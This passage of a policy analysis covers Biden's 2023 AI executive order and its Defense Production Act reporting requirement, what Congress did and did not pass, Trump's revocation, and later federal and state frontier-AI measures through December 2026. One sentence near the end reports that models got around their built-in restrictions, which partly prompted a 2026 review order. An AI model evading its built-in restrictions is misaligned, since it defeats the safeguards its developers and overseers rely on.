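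Hegseth's threat does not appear to have led to a formal order under the Act. It gives some support to the critics who warned in 2024 that Biden's reasoning had no clear limit, although Hegseth did not need Biden's example because Title I was already available to any president. Rozenshtein pointed out that Republicans had called Biden's much milder reporting requirement "overreach".

### What Congress has done with the Act

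A House bill would restrict Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 on April 15. Under the bill, a president could use Title I only to address a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Currently, a president can use it whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for the national defense.

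This would be a modest restraint, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. The bill would also widen the definition of national defense to emphasize public health, which could let officials ask companies about more subjects under section 705. The agency's summary lists no new limit on the power Biden used.

The bill would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, but no senator had introduced a matching version by mid-August. In June 2026, House members also drafted an amendment to the annual defense bill that would place similar limits on Title I (House Rules Committee, 2026).

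Congress has kept the Act in force with short extensions, including one in the stopgap spending law of November 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Act was later due to expire on September 30, 2026. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would have moved that date to December 11. Trump signed the resulting stopgap law on September 2, after the Senate passed it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). The final law almost certainly kept the extension, because the administration was still announcing new uses of the Act in October (CBS News).

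As of December 5, 2026, most of the Act is due to lapse on December 11 unless Congress extends it again. The power Biden used might last longer, because section 705 lets the president demand information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the Act's expiry clause also covers most of Title VII, including section 705, so a company that received a survey after the Act lapsed could argue that the power had already ended.

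## What the order could not do and what Biden asked of Congress

The order let Biden direct most federal agencies and make a few AI companies answer questions. He needed Congress for almost anything else, as he and his advisers said from the start. The laws he specifically requested dealt with privacy and children rather than advanced AI models, and Congress had passed none of them by the time he left office.

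### Limits written into the order

The order's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulatory agencies, so Biden could only make suggestions to them. Under section 7.3, the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance on software that landlords use to screen tenants, while the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to" do so. In section 8, Biden encouraged independent regulators in general to "consider" using their powers "as they deem appropriate".

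Biden's order encouraged the Federal Communications Commission to combat robocalls that use AI. In January 2024, a robocall used a fake of Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The next month, the commission ruled that a 1991 law restricting robocalls covers AI-generated voices. The commission's power came from that law, so it could have made the same ruling without the order.

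Section 13 required agencies to carry out the order's tasks "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". Biden could tell an agency to hire AI experts, but the agency had to pay them from money Congress had already provided. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network in June 2024 that the government had hired hundreds of people and was probably turning away many good ones, because appropriations limited how fast it could grow.

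Under the same section, the order created no "right or benefit" that anyone could enforce in court against the government. A person harmed by an agency's biased software might have a claim under civil rights law, but could not sue the agency for ignoring Biden's instructions. These clauses are routine, and Trump used the same wording in the order that revoked Biden's. Still, they meant that in practice only the White House could enforce most of the order. On the day Biden signed it, Common Dreams quoted Caitlin Seeley George of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who warned that agencies might "do the bare minimum".

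Ifeoma Ajunwa of Emory University complained to NPR that the order did not mandate enforcement against discriminatory AI hiring tools, according to Michigan Public's *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI*. Section 7.3 gave the Labor Secretary a year to publish hiring guidance for federal contractors. That would have helped careful employers understand the law, but it put little pressure on the others.

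### The limits officials described

Three months before the signing, Zients told Axios that legislation was needed to make the administration's actions last, to bring in experts, and to give the government "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable". Biden made some progress on bringing in experts through hiring, but very little on regulatory authority. White House officials told NPR on signing day that wider enforcement power would be up to Congress.

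Zients also told NPR that "the companies can't grade their own homework here". Yet section 4.2 left companies to evaluate their own models, and only Congress could have created the kind of authority his comparison implied.

At a *Washington Post* event on October 26, 2023, reported by MeriTalk, Prabhakar presented the order as one part of a larger plan that also included the companies' commitments, budget office guidance on the government's own use of AI, and legislation "we hope close behind". Schumer said at the same event that "everyone admits the only real answer is legislative". The companies had already made their commitments, and the budget office published its draft guidance two days after Biden signed the order. Congress never passed the legislation, so the plan lacked the only part that could have bound companies permanently.

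In June 2024 Buchanan said the government could not make companies publish some information, including where they got the material for their models. He also said the executive branch had few powers over copyright, because the Copyright Office belongs to the legislative branch and the courts would settle many of the disputes.

Labels for AI-generated content were another gap. Biden had said at the signing that "everyone has a right to know" when AI has made or altered what they are hearing or watching. Buchanan said the government lacked the authority to mandate such labels and was relying on companies that had promised to build the technology. Those promises protect the right only weakly, particularly when a swindler uses software from a company that made no promise.

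### What Biden asked Congress to pass

"We need Congress to act," Biden said at the signing, according to the Biden administration transcript. He asked Congress to stop large technology companies from collecting personal data on children and teenagers online, to ban advertising targeted at children, and to limit the personal data that companies collect on everyone.

None of these laws would have required an AI developer to test a model, protect its weights or delay a dangerous release. Biden had made nearly the same three requests in his State of the Union address in February 2023, months before the White House announced it was drafting an order on AI. He did connect the requests to AI, saying that companies use teenagers' data to work out what will keep them "glued to their device". That harm has little to do with the weapons and cyberattacks he cited to justify using the Defense Production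 Act.

At the signing, Biden did not ask Congress to write the reporting requirement into law. That would have been the obvious request, because the requirement was the part of the order most open to legal challenge and the only duty the order placed directly on AI developers. He probably left the subject to Schumer, whom he credited with developing legislation "to harness the power of AI while keeping Americans safe". The next day he met Schumer and three other senators in the Oval Office. Buchanan, who was there, remembered the meeting as bipartisan and collaborative. In June 2024, Buchanan said the White House would "let Congress work out the details".

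Leaving the drafting to senators is normal, and a White House bill might have lost Schumer Republican votes. But this approach left the administration with no public proposal of its own on the most advanced models, which its officials considered the most urgent part of the problem.

In his State of the Union address on March 7, 2024, Biden asked Congress to protect children's privacy online, to "harness the promise of A.I. and protect us from its peril", and to "ban A.I. voice impersonation", according to VentureBeat's *Pres Biden calls upon Congress to ban AI voice impersonation* (2024). Only the voice ban was a new request. It was also the speech's only explicit goal for AI policy, according to *Biden's State of the Union calls out children's privacy yet again*, a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The rest of what he said about AI was so general that supporters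 of almost any AI bill could have cited it.

### What Congress did with the requests

Congress came closest to passing what Biden asked for on children's privacy. By March 2024, more than 60 senators supported the Kids Online Safety Act, enough to overcome a filibuster, according to Common Sense Media (2024). That July, the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package combining it with the update to the 1998 children's privacy law. The package would have banned targeted advertising to children and teenagers and restricted the collection of their data, covering two of Biden's three requests. The House never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

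His third request, for limits on the data that companies collect about everyone, made less progress. A House committee canceled a vote on a general privacy bill in June 2024. Congress had passed a much narrower law in April 2024, which stops data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive information to foreign adversaries. Congress did not ban AI voice impersonation.

Congress did not pass a law on advanced AI models either. Schumer had said in October 2023 that proposals would take months rather than years, and that he hoped to have legislation before the 2024 election. He also called the effort "about the hardest thing I've attempted to undertake legislatively". Buchanan blamed the slow progress on other business, which did take up much of the year, including aid to Ukraine, the fight over who would be House speaker, and the budget. But the crowded calendar was only part of the problem,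 since the children's bill failed after winning 91 votes in the Senate.

### What ended with the order

In January 2024, Brookings researchers Turner Lee and Malamud warned in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* that without action by Congress, the order's guidelines might remain "toothless and transitory, subject to reversal by the next administration".

"Toothless" was a little too strong. They wrote that the administration's standards could be enforced only on federal agencies, which was true of most of the order. But the day after their article appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent AI companies a survey, and companies that refused to answer could be prosecuted.

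The worry that the order would not last was justified. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked it with one line in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), where it was the 59th of 78 Biden actions he canceled. In the opening section, he criticizes Biden's policies on diversity, immigration and climate but does not mention AI.

Biden's instructions to agencies lapsed at once, including the reporting requirement, but the work agencies had already finished did not automatically disappear. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which told his advisers to review every action taken under Biden's order and identify any that might stand in the way of American "dominance" in AI. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes this as an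 instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models, but the order targeted only the actions identified in the review.

Trump told the budget office to revise its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI rather than cancel them. Congress had required guidance on agencies' use of AI in a 2020 law, so the office could not drop the subject. It replaced both memos in April 2025 but kept extra safeguards for high-impact uses of AI and the chief AI officers that agencies had appointed under Biden.

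The AI Safety Institute also survived, though the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Buchanan had stressed at CSIS in December 2024 that there was "no binding anything" from the institute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to let it examine their systems before release. Its lack of binding authority made it a weak regulator but also made it easy for a Republican administration to keep.

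The legal powers behind Biden's proposed rules on foreign cloud customers and his survey of AI companies also outlasted the order, although his decisions to use them did not. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015 and the legal basis for the cloud rules, remained in effect. The Defense Production Act still gave the president the power to survey AI companies.

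Biden signed his last major order on AI on January 14, 2025, to speed up the building of data centers and other AI infrastructure. Trump left it off his first list of rescinded orders but revoked it that July, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*.

The parts of Biden's policy that lasted best either rested on a law Congress had passed or covered only what companies had agreed to provide. The reporting requirement did neither, so Zients was right in 2023 that only legislation would make the administration's actions last.

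### Did the administration meet every deadline?

Buchanan told his CSIS audience, "We did 100 percent of those deliverables on time." Some evidence supports this. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent its survey two days early, and Buchanan said that the 30 or so largest agencies had appointed their chief AI officers on schedule.

Taken literally, though, the claim was overstated, because some of the work was not yet due. The Commerce Department had 270 days to plan how to promote AI standards abroad, and another 180 days to report on its progress. If it took the full 270 days, the report was due on January 22, 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order. A health department task force had a year from its creation to write a strategic plan, so its deadline could also have fallen in late January.

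Buchanan said in June 2024 that the national security memorandum on AI was due on July 26 and that "we can't miss". Biden did not sign it until October 24, but the order had only required officials to send him a proposed memorandum by the July deadline, so they may still have met it.

Buchanan's claim is therefore believable for the deadlines that had passed, and that would be an impressive record by government standards. The record is weaker evidence of results, because agencies could meet many of the deadlines by publishing guidance, writing a plan or considering whether to act, and none of these guaranteed that a landlord would stop using biased software. The permanent reporting rule for AI developers, which had no deadline in the order, was still unfinished when Biden left office.

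### What filled the gap

Trump first used an executive order of his own against state AI laws in December 2025, telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and asking his advisers to draft a national framework for Congress to pass. Like Biden, he could not cancel state laws by executive order. Buchanan had said in December 2024 that he was confident he and Trump's team agreed on the need for a single standard, because companies did not want "50 standards in the United States".

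Trump later moved closer to Biden's concerns. Klare reports that Trump's order of June 2, 2026 lets the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" and set up a process for developers to submit them for government review before release. Unlike Biden's reporting requirement, this review is voluntary, but it lets officials examine the model itself. Klare attributes the change partly to models that got around their built-in restrictions, and partly to the skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding software flaws. Buchanan's prediction of continuity had looked badly wrong in January 2025, but it was now more plausible.

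Trump then turned to voluntary commitments, as Biden had in 2023. On September 29, 2026, he signed an accord with AI companies on "super intelligence", his administration's term for all AI. Six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The audits go beyond Biden's order. However, the accord does not bind the next president, and a company that breaks its commitments would not be violating a licensing law.

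The states have passed binding laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties for large developers:

| State | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
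| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California also kept the order's main technical threshold. Its law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it has the same weakness that Anthropic's figures showed in Biden's order.

As of December 5, 2026, Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were then pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the same day, reported that Trump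 still opposed regulation.

Lawmakers have since proposed much more than Biden requested. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor, and most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months. Any of these bills that has not passed by the end of this Congress in early January 2027 will expire, as the children's privacy package did two years earlier.
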